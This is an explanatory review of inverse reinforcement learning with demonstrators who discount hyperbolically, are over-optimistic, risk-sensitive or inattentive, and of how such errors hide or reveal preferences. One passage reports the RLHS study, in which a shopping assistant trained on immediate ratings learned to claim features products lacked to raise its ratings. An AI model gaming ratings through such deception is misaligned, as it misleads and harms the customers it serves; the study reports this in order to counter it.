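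Evans and colleagues give their observer much less information than this. It has to infer the rewards, k, β and the demonstrator's beliefs as well as the type, which can be naive, sophisticated or free of discounting, but not resolute. The observer starts with independent, uniform priors over limited ranges of these quantities. It divides the continuous ranges into a grid and calculates the probability of every combination exactly.

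The model was tested on a small map with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting up close but less good overall.

In one episode, Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes the farther of the two donut shops on the way and goes in. If her preference had stayed the same throughout, she would have either gone to the closer branch or walked on to the cafe. Under the model, Alice either chooses very noisily or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them.

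In another episode, Beth goes to the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut shop. A sophisticated planner would do this to escape temptation. This explanation also requires a balance between her preferences and her discounting. If Beth valued the cafe very highly relative to her discounting, she could safely have walked past the donuts, and if she valued it too little, she would have gone for a donut instead.

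Beth's detour also takes her past the Noodle Shop. If that shop is closed and the observer isn't sure Beth knew, she may have taken the detour because she wanted noodles. The model keeps both explanations. Beth probably likes noodles if she strongly believed the shop was open, but otherwise her route isn't evidence about whether she likes them.

The longer route also makes Beth's preferences easier to infer. Without it, she might foresee that she would give in at the donut shop on the way to the cafe, and go straight to the nearer donut shop. She would then behave exactly like someone who prefers donuts.

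In the last case, the same person chooses donuts in two episodes and the cafe in one. An observer without a model of inconsistent discounting infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the cafe visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, because the person takes the same detour to the cafe as Beth, and temptation can explain the donuts. The probability rises if the observer initially considers very noisy behaviour less likely. A probability of 0.59 is close to undecided, so the main difference is that the model avoids a confident wrong answer.

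### Do people read the behaviour in the same way?

The researchers checked these conclusions by asking people to interpret the same walks. They assumed that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations.

The first experiment split 120 participants between Alice's walk and Beth's. They knew that the person on the map had accurate information, and they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They then rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or a long walk. This shows that people find temptation a plausible explanation once they know what the person prefers. It is weaker evidence that they can infer the preference and the temptation together, because the earlier walks had already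 indicated the preference and the researchers had supplied the explanations.

The second experiment removed these hints. Participants saw no earlier walks, couldn't assume that the person had accurate information, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's. Some mentioned temptation, but false beliefs and simple preferences were more common explanations. For example, participants suggested that Alice might not have known about the closer donut shop or might have preferred the one she went to.

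The model and the participants had the same three leading explanations for each walk, and both ranked temptation below false beliefs and preferences. Even if the observer knows that Alice is naive, her walk is fairly unlikely, because only a narrow range of preferences would produce it. The agreement is encouraging for the model, but it also means that a person or an algorithm can seldom identify hyperbolic discounting with confidence from a single episode.

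In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes with two visits to the donut shop and one to the cafe, and 27 of them (54%) concluded that the person preferred the cafe, close to the model's 0.59. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but it can't be statistically distinguished from an even split. They report a 95% margin of error of 7 percentage points, which already puts 50% within the interval, and the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives a margin about twice as large. The result suggests that many people don't simply take the most frequent choice to be the preferred one, but it doesn't show that most people would infer a preference for the cafe.

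Agreement with human judges is also a limited standard, because people might share the model's mistakes and nobody can check the preferences of an imaginary walker. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for later work.

### A hyperbolic curve without a change of mind

To simulate a hyperbolic discounter, researchers have to fit the discount factor 1/(1 + kt), which depends on the total delay t, into the Bellman equation, which works one step at a time. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* explains that applying the hyperbolic formula afresh at each step doesn't work. If k is 1, a ten-step wait should reduce a reward to 1/11 of its value, but applying the formula at each step would discount it exponentially, halving it ten times to 1/1,024.

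Evans and colleagues solve this by carrying the delay d through the calculation. Chan and colleagues use a different formula, which they take from earlier work by Alexander and Brown:

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) × (r + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′))

This has the right shape but loses the reversals. Take a single positive reward M with nothing after it. If the demonstrator is about to receive it, its value is M. One step earlier, its value is M/(1 + kM), and taking the reciprocal gives 1/V = 1/M + k. Each further step of waiting adds another k, so after n steps:

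1/V = 1/M + nk

As a function of n, this is a hyperbola. But delaying two rewards by the same number of extra steps raises 1/V by the same amount for each, so it never changes which is worth more.

In the dollar example, the recursive formula with a k of 0.01 gives the $100 reward the same values as ordinary hyperbolic discounting with a k of 1.

| Discounting | $100 now | $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days | $110 in 31 days |
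|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hyperbolic, k = 1 | $100 | $55.00 | $3.23 | $3.44 |
| Recursive, k = 0.01 | $100 | $52.38 | $3.23 | $3.13 |

Someone who discounts recursively prefers the $100 at both distances, and never buys a gym membership only to go home. If going home is the best choice at the door, being at the door is worth 0, so the formula makes buying worth −1 for any k. Chan and colleagues' results for hyperbolic discounting therefore describe a demonstrator who is steeply impatient at first and less so later, but keeps to plans. They aren't evidence about how well an observer can interpret broken plans.

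Under the formula, the value of a reward n steps in advance can't exceed 1/(nk), however large the reward is, so very large distant rewards become almost indistinguishable. A better future can also make the whole sequence worth less. With a k of 1, a reward of 2 followed by nothing has a value of 2, but the same reward followed by a future worth 10 has a value of 12/11, or about 1.1.

Alexander and Brown's original formula divides the kV(s′) term by a scaling factor, the reward expected in that trial. *Discounting of reward sequences* (Zarr, Alexander and Brown, 2014) explains that without this factor, the discount rate would rise with the size of the reward. For a single reward of M, the scaled formula gives M/(1 + nk), which is ordinary hyperbolic discounting. It is less clear whether the formula also reproduces people's efforts to commit themselves in advance. Other researchers had reported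 that it couldn't, but Zarr and colleagues reply that it can in unpublished simulations, if the factor counts only the rewards still to come.

They also tested how people value several payments in a row by asking 25 participants to choose between an immediate sum and three later payments of $1,000, all hypothetical. The recursive formula implies that rewards close together raise each other's value. Discounting each payment separately and adding up the results generally fitted the choices better, even though two of the researchers had invented the recursive formula. The sample was small and the answers were noisy, but the result is another reason to prefer models like the one by Evans and colleagues, which also add up separately discounted rewards.

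Another way to get a hyperbola from step-by-step calculations is to average many exponential discounters. If their discount factors γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward at delay t is exactly 1/(1 + t). An observer who pools data from many people could therefore mistake them for hyperbolic discounters, even if each person has a constant γ and never breaks a plan.

### How present-biased are people?

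Most human estimates use the quasi-hyperbolic model, in which a b of 1 means no present bias. Cheung and colleagues combined 86 studies and, after correcting for selective reporting, found an average b of 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as real consumption.

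*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) covers 220 estimates of b from a single kind of experiment, in which participants divide a budget between an earlier and a later date, and researchers vary the dates and the interest earned by waiting. In the effort versions, participants decide when to do tedious tasks. The meta-analysis found a b close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort. Correcting for selective reporting raised the effort range to between 0.90 and 0.93.

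One reason for the difference may be that people don't consume money when they receive it. A payment today can pay for dinner next week, so the payment date is a poor guide to when the person will enjoy the money, whereas a task is unpleasant while they do it. How soon an "immediate" payment arrives also matters. In studies with money, present bias was stronger when people received it by the end of the session than when they received it later the same day. An observer who models behaviour in steps of a day could miss a bias that lasts only a few hours.

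These averages imply fewer reversals than the textbook examples suggest. With a b of 0.938 and almost no other discounting, $110 tomorrow is worth about $103 today, so the average person would wait for it rather than take $100 now. With a b of 0.75, it would be worth $82.50, and they would take the $100.

The gym example changes in the same way. If γ is 1 and the costs are as before, a naive person with a b of 0.75 buys the membership and then goes home when the benefit of exercise is between 17.3 and 21.3. With a b of 0.9, the range shrinks to between 17.1 and 17.8, and with 0.938 it disappears. So an average present bias leads to broken plans only when the costs and benefits are fairly close. But present bias varies between people, and a strongly biased minority could account for many of the broken plans an observer sees.

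Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, propose that people seem to discount hyperbolically largely because valuing a delayed payment is difficult, so some of the measured bias may not be a preference. To test this, they gave participants the same arithmetic without the delay. For example, participants had to value $50 that had shrunk by 4% 12 times in a row, and would receive any payment immediately. Because nothing was delayed, the correct answer was $30.64 regardless of a participant's time preferences.

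People made the same kind of error as they do with real delays, valuing the money too little after a few rounds of shrinking and too much after many. Their apparent impatience fell as the number of rounds grew, and this fall was 86% as strong as in ordinary choices about delayed money, where impatience fell with the length of the delay. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to the task without delays gave a b of 0.85, although the task involved no present bias.

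Similar errors in two tasks could have different causes, so Enke and colleagues looked for other signs of difficulty. Among the 500 participants who did both tasks, valuations in one had a correlation of 0.34 with valuations in the other. In a separate group of 645, choices that participants were sure of and repeated consistently showed only a tenth as much decline in impatience as the rest. Presenting the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems, with a time limit, made choices more hyperbolic. Most questions about delayed money were hypothetical, but uncertainty was linked to hyperbolic choices in the same way in a version with real food-delivery vouchers.

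This evidence is strong for choices about money and vouchers. It may apply less to smoking or skipping the gym, where people don't calculate the result of repeated discounting and the larger bias that Cheung and colleagues found for non-monetary rewards is more relevant.

Enke and colleagues also tested for reversals directly by adding the same delay of several months to both payments. People became more patient, as present bias predicts, but annual impatience fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points. The effect didn't depend on how sure people were of their answers, and it had the opposite sign in the task without real delays. Difficulty therefore can't explain it. The effect looks like true present bias, but it is much smaller than the bias estimated from the shape of the curve.

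An observer who fits the discount rate k to people's valuations of delayed money, then uses it to predict broken plans, will predict too many. A better test is to offer the same pair of rewards twice, once soon and once further in the future. The time between the two rewards is the same in both offers, so misjudging it should affect both choices alike.

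## What does an over-optimistic demonstrator do, and can false beliefs be told from tastes?

Unlike a short-sighted demonstrator, who gives the future too little weight, an optimistic one may weigh it correctly but expects it to turn out too well. In the row of squares, the optimist was wrong about how often the café was open. An observer who assumed the optimist's beliefs were accurate mistook this error for a strong taste for the café.

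### Optimism, illusion of control and overconfidence

Chan and colleagues model optimism by tilting the probabilities of the possible next states:

P′(s′) ∝ P(s′) × exp(ω × value of s′)

The value of s′ includes the reward for reaching it and the discounted value of everything that follows. At ω = 0 the demonstrator's beliefs are accurate. A positive ω shifts probability towards good outcomes, and a negative ω makes the demonstrator a pessimist. Changing ω does not affect the probability of outcomes that are certain or impossible, so optimism has no effect in a deterministic world.

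The size of the error depends on what is at stake. If a walker values the café at 10 and going hungry at 0, an ω of 0.26 raises the apparent chance of finding it open from 40% to 90%. If the walker values the café at only 2, the same ω raises it to just 53%. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling ω, so an estimate of ω means little until the observer has fixed the units of reward.

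People also overestimate how far they can control random events. Chan and colleagues model this illusion of control by raising each probability to a power n and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. An n above 1 makes likely outcomes seem even more likely, whether they are good or bad. With a very large n, the demonstrator acts as if the most likely outcome were certain. With an n of 0, the demonstrator acts as if every possible outcome were equally likely.

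Shah and colleagues simulate a similar error, overconfidence, in which the demonstrator overestimates the probability of the most likely next state. The table shows how the errors change the apparent chance of winning a gamble with a reward of 3 or -3.

| Demonstrator | True chance 30% | True chance 50% | True chance 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, ω = 0.5 | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Pessimist, ω = −0.5 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
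| Illusion of control, n = 3 | 7% | 50% | 93% |

Optimism and overconfidence look alike when the most likely outcome is good. In Shah and colleagues' grids, a move usually succeeds but sometimes sends the demonstrator sideways. The overconfident demonstrator takes the shortest path past dangerous squares, as an optimist might. The two errors have opposite effects when losing is more likely, because an optimist expects to win while an overconfident demonstrator becomes even surer of losing.

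Chan and colleagues give an example of how optimism can reveal preferences. On an icy grid, one move in five slips sideways, and falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10. From a square next to a hole, an accurate planner steps away from the hole, whichever of two rewards is larger. An optimist with an ω of 3.16 risks the fall and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns which reward the demonstrator prefers. In a related set of simulations, optimism was the most informative error.

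It is less clear how common this error is among people. Chan and colleagues cite work by the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and others for the claim that many people systematically misjudge their chances of good and bad events, some too hopefully and some too gloomily. Many studies of optimism ask people to compare their own risk with the average person's, and most people say theirs is lower. Critics reply that most people can be right about this. If one person in ten has a 41% risk of a disease and the other nine each have a 1% risk, the average risk is 5%, and nine people in ten are below it. So these comparisons alone can't show that people are too optimistic.

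### One gamble, several explanations

Suppose a demonstrator can accept a payment of 1 or toss a fair coin. Heads wins a concert ticket that the demonstrator values at 3, and tails costs 3. The toss is worth 0 on average, so someone with accurate beliefs and no liking for risk takes the payment.

An optimist with an ω of 0.5 multiplies the probability of winning by exp(1.5) = 4.48 and the probability of losing by exp(−1.5) = 0.22. After rescaling, the optimist believes the chance of winning is 0.95 and the toss is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7, and takes it.

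An observer knows everything about this choice except the ticket's value, and assumes the demonstrator's beliefs are correct. For the toss to beat the payment, half the ticket's value minus half of 3 must be more than 1, so the observer concludes the ticket is worth more than 5. An observer who knew that ω was 0.5 would conclude only that it is worth more than 1.4, which is less precise but true.

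The error grows when one chance event leads to another. Suppose a first coin decides whether the optimist makes this toss or goes home with nothing. The toss is worth no more than going home, but the optimist values it at 2.7 and so believes the first coin has an 80% chance of leading to it.

A taste for risk explains the original choice just as well. A demonstrator might have accurate beliefs but value an outcome of x at exp(0.5x), so that each extra unit adds more value than the one before. Winning is then worth 4.48 and losing is worth 0.22, so the toss is worth 2.35 on average. The payment is worth only 1.65, so this demonstrator also tosses the coin.

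The numbers 4.48 and 0.22 appear in both calculations. The optimist multiplies the probabilities by them, and the risk-lover uses them as the values of the outcomes. Since the demonstrator's choice depends on probability multiplied by value, we can't tell from a single gamble whether the demonstrator's probabilities or values are unusual.

Offering gambles of different sizes can help an observer tell optimism from a taste for risk, if the observer trusts the formulas used for each. The optimist values a toss for plus or minus 3 at 2.7 and a toss for plus or minus 1 at 0.46. An exponential risk-lover who valued the larger toss the same would value the smaller one at 0.72, so only the optimist would take a sure payment of 0.6 over the smaller toss. But a taste for risk doesn't have to follow an exponential curve, and a more flexible curve could match both of the optimist's valuations.

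### Observations that could separate them

Choices without chance show how much the demonstrator values the ticket itself. Suppose the observer offers either the ticket or a payment of 4, with no coin involved. Someone who values the ticket at more than 5 takes the ticket, while the optimist and the risk-lover both take the money. The observer can use this choice to correct the estimate of the ticket's value, but not to tell optimism from a taste for risk, since neither affects a choice between certain outcomes.

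The observer could also ask the person how likely they are to win. A risk-lover should answer 50%, and an optimist might answer 95%. The person must care which way the toss goes, because optimism in this model disappears when both outcomes are equally good. Even then, someone may answer 50% because they know the coin is fair, and still act as if they were lucky.

Another test is to repeat the toss and show the person each result. Five wins and five losses are about 4,000 times more likely if the chance of winning is 50% than if it is 95%. Someone who was only mistaken about the coin should learn this and stop betting. A risk-lover has no reason to stop, and neither does Chan and colleagues' optimist, who starts from the correct probabilities and skews them towards winning at every toss.

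| Explanation of the toss | Ticket or a sure 4? | Stated chance of winning | After many tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket worth more than 5 | ticket | 50% | continues |
| Wrong idea of the coin | money | 95% | stops |
| Optimism at every toss | money | 95%, if stated honestly | continues |
| Taste for risk | money | 50% | continues |

The last two rows can be told apart only by what the demonstrator says, so an observer who relies on behaviour needs further assumptions about the form of the optimism or of the taste for risk.

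### Learning beliefs from tasks with a known purpose

An observer who knows what someone wants can infer what they believe from their behaviour. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, start with tasks whose rewards are known, such as reaching a marked target. They assume that the demonstrator chooses nearly the best actions according to their own idea of how actions affect the world. The unknown in the Bellman equation is then the transition probabilities T, rather than the reward, as is usual. The algorithm finds the T that makes the recorded actions most probable, and the observer uses that T to infer rewards in new tasks.

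With a single known task, the algorithm can find a useless explanation of the demonstrator's actions, which is that they are so optimistic that they expect the best possible outcome whatever they do. Reddy and colleagues prevent this by using several tasks with different targets and requiring one set of beliefs to fit them all. They also try assuming that the demonstrator may confuse one action with another but expects only results that some available action could produce.

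An observer can require the same beliefs in every task if the demonstrator misunderstands the controls, but not if the demonstrator is an optimist. Suppose a boat drifts randomly to the left or right. An optimist expects it to drift toward the target, so no single T describes their beliefs both when the target is on the left and when it is on the right. The observer would instead have to use the known tasks to estimate ω, which stays the same while the beliefs change.

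Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on a simulated grid, with a demonstrator whose beliefs about movement were badly wrong. Standard IRL failed to learn the rewards, but learning the beliefs first made accurate inference possible. A method that learned beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, and the researchers say that learning the right beliefs is usually too difficult when the rewards are unknown. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) places biased beliefs and imperfect knowledge in a more general framework for describing behaviour.

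The test with people instead aimed to help them play a game. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as the known tasks. Players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm explained their actions best by assuming that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. For each action a player chose, the program then inferred the effect the player expected and substituted the action whose real effect was closest to it.

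With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. These results show that the inferred beliefs were useful, but they are weaker evidence that the beliefs were correct. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and slower flight might benefit any player with slow reactions, whatever they believed about gravity. The study didn't test whether the method could recover a person's unknown rewards.

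### Caution on the road

Drivers who leave a large gap might overrate the chance that the car ahead will brake, or they might know the chance and dislike the risk. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) covers both possibilities with one model. In the model, the demonstrator judges each option by its worst average result over a set of probability distributions.

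In the coin example, a person might consider every chance of winning from 40% to 60%. They would value the toss using the worst case, 40%, which gives 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.6. A set containing only the true probability gives the ordinary average of 0, and a set containing every possible probability gives −3, as if losing were certain. Because the model always picks the worst case in the set, it cannot represent Chan and colleagues' optimist, who leans towards whichever outcome is better. It can still represent a fixed belief that happens to be too hopeful.

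Sets of probabilities can explain some choices that a person's taste for money can't. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black pays $10. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the driving study, points out that no utility function fits both choices. However much someone values $10, they would have to think that red and black each had a less than 50% chance of being drawn from the second urn. Both choices make sense if the person considers a range from 40% to 60% for each colour and judges each bet by the lowest probability, because the second urn is then worth $4 to them and the first $5. We still can't tell from the choices whether this person expects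 bad luck or dislikes unknown odds.

To find the set, the observer starts with every possible distribution and uses each choice to remove some. For example, suppose someone gives up a sure 0.5 for a gamble that wins 3 or loses 1. The gamble must be worth at least 0.5 under even the worst distribution in their set, so the observer can remove every distribution that puts the chance of winning below 37.5%.

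This calculation requires the value of each outcome, which Majumdar and colleagues obtained from moments when drivers faced no uncertainty. Ten people played a simulated driving game in which they followed an erratic car, scoring more for staying close and facing heavy penalties for passing it. Every two seconds, the lead car began one of five movements, picked at random, and continued it until the next pick. Once a movement was picked, drivers could react without guessing, so their reactions showed how they weighed closeness against other concerns. Their driving just before each pick then showed how they dealt with the risk.

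One driver dropped back before every choice and closed the gap afterwards, while another stayed close throughout. Almost all the distributions in the set inferred for the cautious driver gave the lead car a high chance of slowing down, although the true chance was only 2.5%. The cautious driver may have falsely believed that slowdowns were likely. Nobody told the drivers the probabilities, and a practice minute with 30 choices had a 47% chance of containing no slowdown. But a driver who knew the true chance and hated collisions more than their reactions suggested could have behaved the same way.

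The model with risk aversion predicted following distance better than the one without it for eight of the ten drivers, by up to about 30%. It did much worse for one driver, with an error of 11.6 against 5.6, because the inferred set covered almost every possible distribution. Largely because of that driver, the average error over all ten was only slightly lower with risk aversion (5.85) than without it (5.96). The model describes some drivers well, but a minute of driving may not be enough to fit it reliably.

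Without chance-free moments, the observer has to infer the costs and probabilities together. Singh and colleagues estimate the products of probabilities and cost weights, such as the probability of braking times the weight on distance. The probabilities add up to 1, and so do the weights, so adding the right products together recovers each probability and weight separately. In a simulated example with 200 choices, the estimated weights were close to the true ones. The method doesn't guarantee this in general, because the estimated products may not correspond to any single set of weights. Widely scattered estimates of the weights are a warning that the separation has failed.

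### Risks that the demonstrator doesn't notice

A driver who crosses an icy patch at full speed may not have formed any belief about the ice. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model people who plan with only some of the objects around them. Attending to an object improves the plan if the object matters, but has a small mental cost. The probability of attending to a set of objects C is proportional to:

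exp(value of the resulting plan − number of objects in C + bias)

The bias makes some kinds of objects easier to notice than others. Someone used to driving in North Dakota may look for ice out of habit, while a driver from southern California may ignore it.

In their simple driving grid, reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a parked car loses 100 points, and driving on ice carries a 40% chance of slipping sideways. A driver who attends to everything avoids both ice patches on the map. One with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses the patch where slipping is less dangerous, and one with a strong bias crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

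An observer who assumes full attention might conclude that the driver likes ice. Banerjee and colleagues tested this explanation on 100 simulated drives. They gave standard IRL the true reward function and let it adjust the driver's noise and discount factor, add a bonus for driving on ice, and add an extra bonus for ice between traffic cones. The best fit was still poor. The original driver used two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted one mostly used the first, drove more erratically and sometimes missed the goal.

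Here, a mistaken belief about the road produced behaviour that a simple taste for ice couldn't reproduce. But the test allowed only two kinds of bonus, and a more flexible reward function might have fitted the behaviour better.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried to recover the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers, using 125 drives from each. The estimates were good for ice and cones but worse for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers usually attend to parked cars whatever their bias, so their behaviour reveals little about that bias. In a further test with ten real traffic scenes and 215 simulated drivers, the researchers recovered the biases from about 12 minutes of driving each. The observer knew the true rewards in all these tests, so the results don't show whether the method can separate inattention from unknown preferences. The researchers haven't yet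 tested the method on human drivers.

### Showing people the consequences first

An observer who can collect new judgements may not need a model of optimism. If people see the consequences of a choice before they judge it, they no longer have to predict them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models trained on human ratings. A shopping assistant rewarded for customers' ratings at the end of a chat can raise those ratings by making customers too hopeful. The assistant causes this optimism, but it distorts the ratings as a customer's own optimism would.

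In their method, hindsight simulation, a second model simulates what the customer does and what happens next, such as whether a new television has the resolution they need. The evaluator sees this outcome before rating the chat. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating if the exaggeration doesn't affect the simulated product.

Liang and colleagues trained assistants in an artificial shop where the assistant, but not the customer, could see the products' features. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger language model played the customers and evaluators during training.

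When trained on immediate ratings, the assistant learned to claim features that products didn't have. Its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' average score fell to −0.71. Training with hindsight gave an average rating of only 0.41, but the customers' average score was +0.18. That score was still +0.12 when the assistant's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes.

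The researchers then tested two trained assistants with 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, so the researchers knew what counted as a good purchase. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
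| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People at first rated the two assistants almost the same, although one served them much better. This is strong evidence that ratings given before the outcome can fail to reflect a large difference in what people get. It is less direct evidence about training on human hindsight, because a language model made the training judgements.

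The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the difference in value between two options by at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With a γ of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50.

Luck can mislead evaluators too. Suppose the coin in the earlier gamble comes up heads 60% of the time, so the toss is worth 0.6 on average, less than the sure payment of 1. A Boltzmann-rational evaluator with a β of 1 who sees one result prefers the toss 88% of the time after a win and 2% after a loss, or 54% overall. A reward model fitted to these comparisons would rank the toss above the payment. This matters less in the shop, because a television either has the feature or lacks it. Where chance plays a larger part, evaluators could give each simulated outcome a numerical score, and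 averaging the scores over many outcomes would rank the payment first.

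## How much does each error hide or reveal about preferences?

An error can reveal preferences as well as hide them. An optimist who risks falling on the ice to reach the larger of two rewards shows the observer which one is larger, while a demonstrator who plans only 5 steps ahead reveals nothing about a reward 10 steps away. To compare the two effects, Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of error in the same environments and measured how well an observer could infer the reward function from demonstrations with each one.

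### Eight errors in the same environments

The researchers generated 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Every action led to one of two next states, with random probabilities. Three states paid a reward when the demonstrator left them, and each reward could take four values, giving 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate reward functions.

Six of the errors were Boltzmann noise, optimism, the illusion of control, hyperbolic discounting and the two kinds of myopia. The other two were prospect bias, which compresses large gains and losses and can make losses count for more than gains, and caring about the best moment of an experience instead of the total. For comparison, a perfect planner used the correct γ of 0.99.

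The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly to all 64 candidate reward functions, so approximation error couldn't have caused a poor result. The researchers scored the observer by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. An observer that is certain of the right answer scores 0, and one that spreads its probability evenly over the 64 candidates scores ln 64 ≈ 4.16.

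At first, the observer knew the type and strength of each demonstrator's error. For every error except prospect bias, there was at least one strength at which the observer, given enough behaviour, learned more than it did from the perfect planner. This advantage grew with the length of the record. At 30 steps, the observer learned most from an optimist (ω = 3.16), followed by a demonstrator with the illusion of control (n = 0.1) and then one with Boltzmann noise (β = 10).

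Prospect bias may be the exception because it changes how the demonstrator perceives rewards but not how it plans. The demonstrator behaves exactly like a perfect planner with a different reward function, so there is no obvious reason for its behaviour to reveal more than a perfect planner's would.

This comparison used each error at the strength that was best for inference. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. The best strengths also look unlike human errors. In the earlier coin toss for plus or minus 3, an optimist with an ω of 3.16 would put the chance of losing at about 1 in 170 million. An n of 0.1 is the reverse of an illusion of control, because it makes an outcome with an 80% chance seem only 53% likely. The experiment shows that errors can reveal more about preferences than perfect planning does, but it doesn't show that errors of a typical human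 size usually do.

### Why a mistake can reveal more

Chan and colleagues explain the result through the mutual information between the reward function and the policy:

I(reward; policy) = H(reward) − H(reward | policy)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(reward) is the observer's average log loss before seeing any behaviour. H(reward | policy) is the average log loss once the observer knows the whole policy and how the demonstrator plans. The difference is the most any observer could learn from the behaviour.

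The walker in the row of squares shows how an error can raise or lower this number. Suppose the kiosk is worth 5, the café is equally likely to be worth 7, 8, 10 or 12, and the walker never slips. The observer knows the walker's γ and starts with a log loss of ln 4 = 1.386. From squares 3 and 4 the walker always heads for the café, so only the choice on square 2 gives information about the café's value.

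| Walker's γ | Café worth 7 | Café worth 8 | Café worth 10 | Café worth 12 | Average log loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | right | right | right | 1.386 |
| 0.75 | left | left | right | right | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | left | left | left | right | 0.824 |
| 0.5 | left | left | left | left | 1.386 |

The patient walker goes to the café in all four cases, so the observer learns nothing about which case is true. With moderate impatience, the walker's choice narrows the cases to one of two groups, but with severe impatience the observer again can't tell them apart.

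The ranking reverses with other candidate values. If the café might be worth 5.5, 6, 7 or 8, the patient walker goes left for the two lower values and right for the two higher ones, while the walker with a γ of 0.75 always goes left. Impatience raises the value at which the walker chooses the café, which helps the observer only if the new threshold falls among the candidate values. Chan and colleagues report averages over many environments, so an error that makes behavior more informative on average could still hide what an observer wants to know in a particular case.

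Two propositions by Chan and colleagues show how large the gap can be. In a simple example, a person can press a button for a cup of tea, worth either 1 or 2, or do nothing, which is worth 0. A perfect planner presses the button whatever the tea is worth, so the mutual information between the choice and the tea's value is 0. A strange planner who presses the button only when the tea is worth 1 reveals its value completely. Proposition 1 shows that, for any number of states, there are environments where a perfect planner reveals nothing about the reward function and a faulty but deterministic planner reveals it exactly. Chan and colleagues accept that this kind of error is contrived.

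Proposition 2 replaces the contrived planner with a Boltzmann-rational one. With a β of 1, a person presses the button 73% of the time if the tea is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2, 95% if 3 and 98% if 4. Each value produces a different frequency, so the policy identifies the value however many candidates there are. The perfect planner always presses, so its policy again reveals nothing about which of these values is correct.

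The proposition assumes that the observer knows the exact frequencies, which a real observer would have to estimate. With these four candidates, watching a single choice lowers the average log loss only from 1.386 to 1.340. The observer would need around 200 choices to reach odds of 20 to 1 between a value of 3 and a value of 4.

An observer who only wants to copy good behaviour at the same machine would do better to watch the perfect planner. But the tea's exact value matters when the environment changes. Suppose the button starts to dispense tea only 30% of the time, and the person loses 1 otherwise. Pressing it is worthwhile if the tea is worth 3 or 4, but not if it is worth 1 or 2. A long record of the noisy person's choices can show which case applies, but the perfect planner's old behaviour can't. Chan and colleagues prove that such situations exist.

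The guarantees in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later paper on transferring rewards to new environments, also require some randomness in the demonstrator. This randomness makes the reward function identifiable, so the guarantees weaken as the demonstrator becomes more predictable.

Even without any error, behaviour can also reveal more about preferences when the decision is harder. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw, 2021) shows that preferences are easier to identify when people decide under more uncertainty. A doctor who knows a patient is ill will treat them under almost any preferences. A doctor who sees a 30% chance of illness has to weigh a needless treatment against a missed disease, so the decision reveals more about how much each matters to them.

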